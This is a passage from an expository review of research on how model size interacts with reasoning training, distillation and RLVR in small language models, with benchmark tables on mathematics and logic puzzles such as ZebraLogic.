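Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, measured the trade-off between model size and reasoning in a controlled experiment. They had the largest Qwen3 model answer the same prompts with thinking on and off. They then trained two copies of Qwen2.5 base models at each of five sizes, one on each set of answers, so that the copies differed only in whether their training examples included reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly more than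 the 53.6% scored by the 14-billion-parameter model trained on brief answers.

The result usually reversed when student models were compared by the computation used to train them. A 7-billion-parameter model that gave brief answers did about as well on open-ended mathematics as a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which took 1.6 times as much computation to train. The brief-answer models had a larger advantage on multiple-choice questions. None of the 18 tests was a combinatorial puzzle, and the Qwen3 scores suggest that reasoning would bring more improvement per unit of training computation on ZebraLogic, where even the largest non-thinking model falls far behind.

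Larger models also do better among those that reason. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-8B by 6.43% on average across mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming, and that GPT-OSS-120B beat GPT-OSS-20B by 7.38%. Larger models also waste fewer tokens. *When2Think* (2026) tested Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on altered school arithmetic problems and found that the smaller reasoning models wrote more. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, so a small model uses many of its tokens on wrong answers.

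### Whether reasoning needs a minimum size

Very small models sometimes get worse when they learn to reason. These are the differences in Boizard and colleagues' experiment between students that learned from reasoning and students that learned from brief answers, in percentage points:

| Student size | General training data, open-ended maths | General training data, general multiple choice | Maths training data, open-ended maths | Maths training data, general open-ended questions |
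|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +4.7 | −6.1 | −5.3 | −23.6 |
| 1.5 billion | +19.6 | −0.2 | +3.2 | −12.5 |
| 3 billion | +15.5 | +3.6 | +12.0 | −11.2 |
| 7 billion | +21.3 | +5.2 | +14.0 | −6.1 |
| 14 billion | +21.1 | +8.1 | +14.9 | −1.6 |

Larger student models generally benefit more from reasoning, but there is no single size at which it starts to help. Reasoning improved even the smallest student's results on open-ended mathematics when the training data was general, but it slightly worsened the largest student's results on general open-ended questions when the training data was mathematical.

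The researchers write that reasoning becomes worth the extra compute on open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters, though it can also make smaller models more accurate. They describe this threshold inconsistently. In one passage they write that reasoning models with at least 7 billion parameters are among the most efficient to train, but in another they write that no reasoning model of any size matched a brief-answer model with the same training budget.

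In RLVR, a model's initial success rate matters more directly than its size. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 base model started at 3.5% and improved after a delay, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version started at 0.3%. At those rates, about 25% of the larger model's groups of eight attempts would contain a success, compared with only 2.4% of the smaller model's.

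Fine-tuning can change that starting rate without changing the model's size. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate to 8.0%, more than twice the larger base model's rate. In the same study, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learned well after fine-tuning that favoured the right outputs and failed entirely after fine-tuning that suppressed them. An apparent minimum size for RLVR may often be a minimum success rate, which small models reach less often on a given set of problems.

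Models below 1 billion parameters can also benefit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions with a search tool, and the model's score rose well above its starting level without any distillation during the training. On ZebraLogic, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 30.3% of the grids with thinking on, more than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. If there is a minimum model size for long reasoning to work on puzzles, it is below 0.6 billion parameters.

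### The teacher and the benchmark

DeepSeek's distilled models are a useful contrast with Qwen3 because they learned from a different teacher and through SFT alone. The Qwen3 Technical Report gives results for several of them on the same puzzles. The table compares them with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size.

| Family and size | ZebraLogic, instruct | ZebraLogic, distilled | Gap | AutoLogi, instruct | AutoLogi, distilled | Gap |
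|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3.4% | 4.9% | 1.5 | 22.5% | 19.1% | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.8% | 37.1% | 24.3 | 30.9% | 63.4% | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 19.7% | 59.1% | 39.4 | 57.4% | 78.6% | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 26.1% | 69.6% | 43.5 | 65.5% | 74.6% | 9.1 |

On ZebraLogic, this gap grows from almost nothing to 43.5 points as model size increases. A model with about 1.5 billion parameters can still reason through a logic grid, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 63.2% of the same puzzles, almost 60 points more than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

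The small distilled model scored 83.9% on MATH-500, ahead of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3's 77.6%, but solved only a sixth as many logic grids. It started from a model specialised in mathematics, whereas Qwen3 had broader and longer pretraining and a second stage of distillation in which it trained on its own answers. Any of these differences could explain why only Qwen3 could use long reasoning on puzzles. To separate them, researchers would have to train the same small base model with each teacher and each method, then test each resulting model on the same grids.
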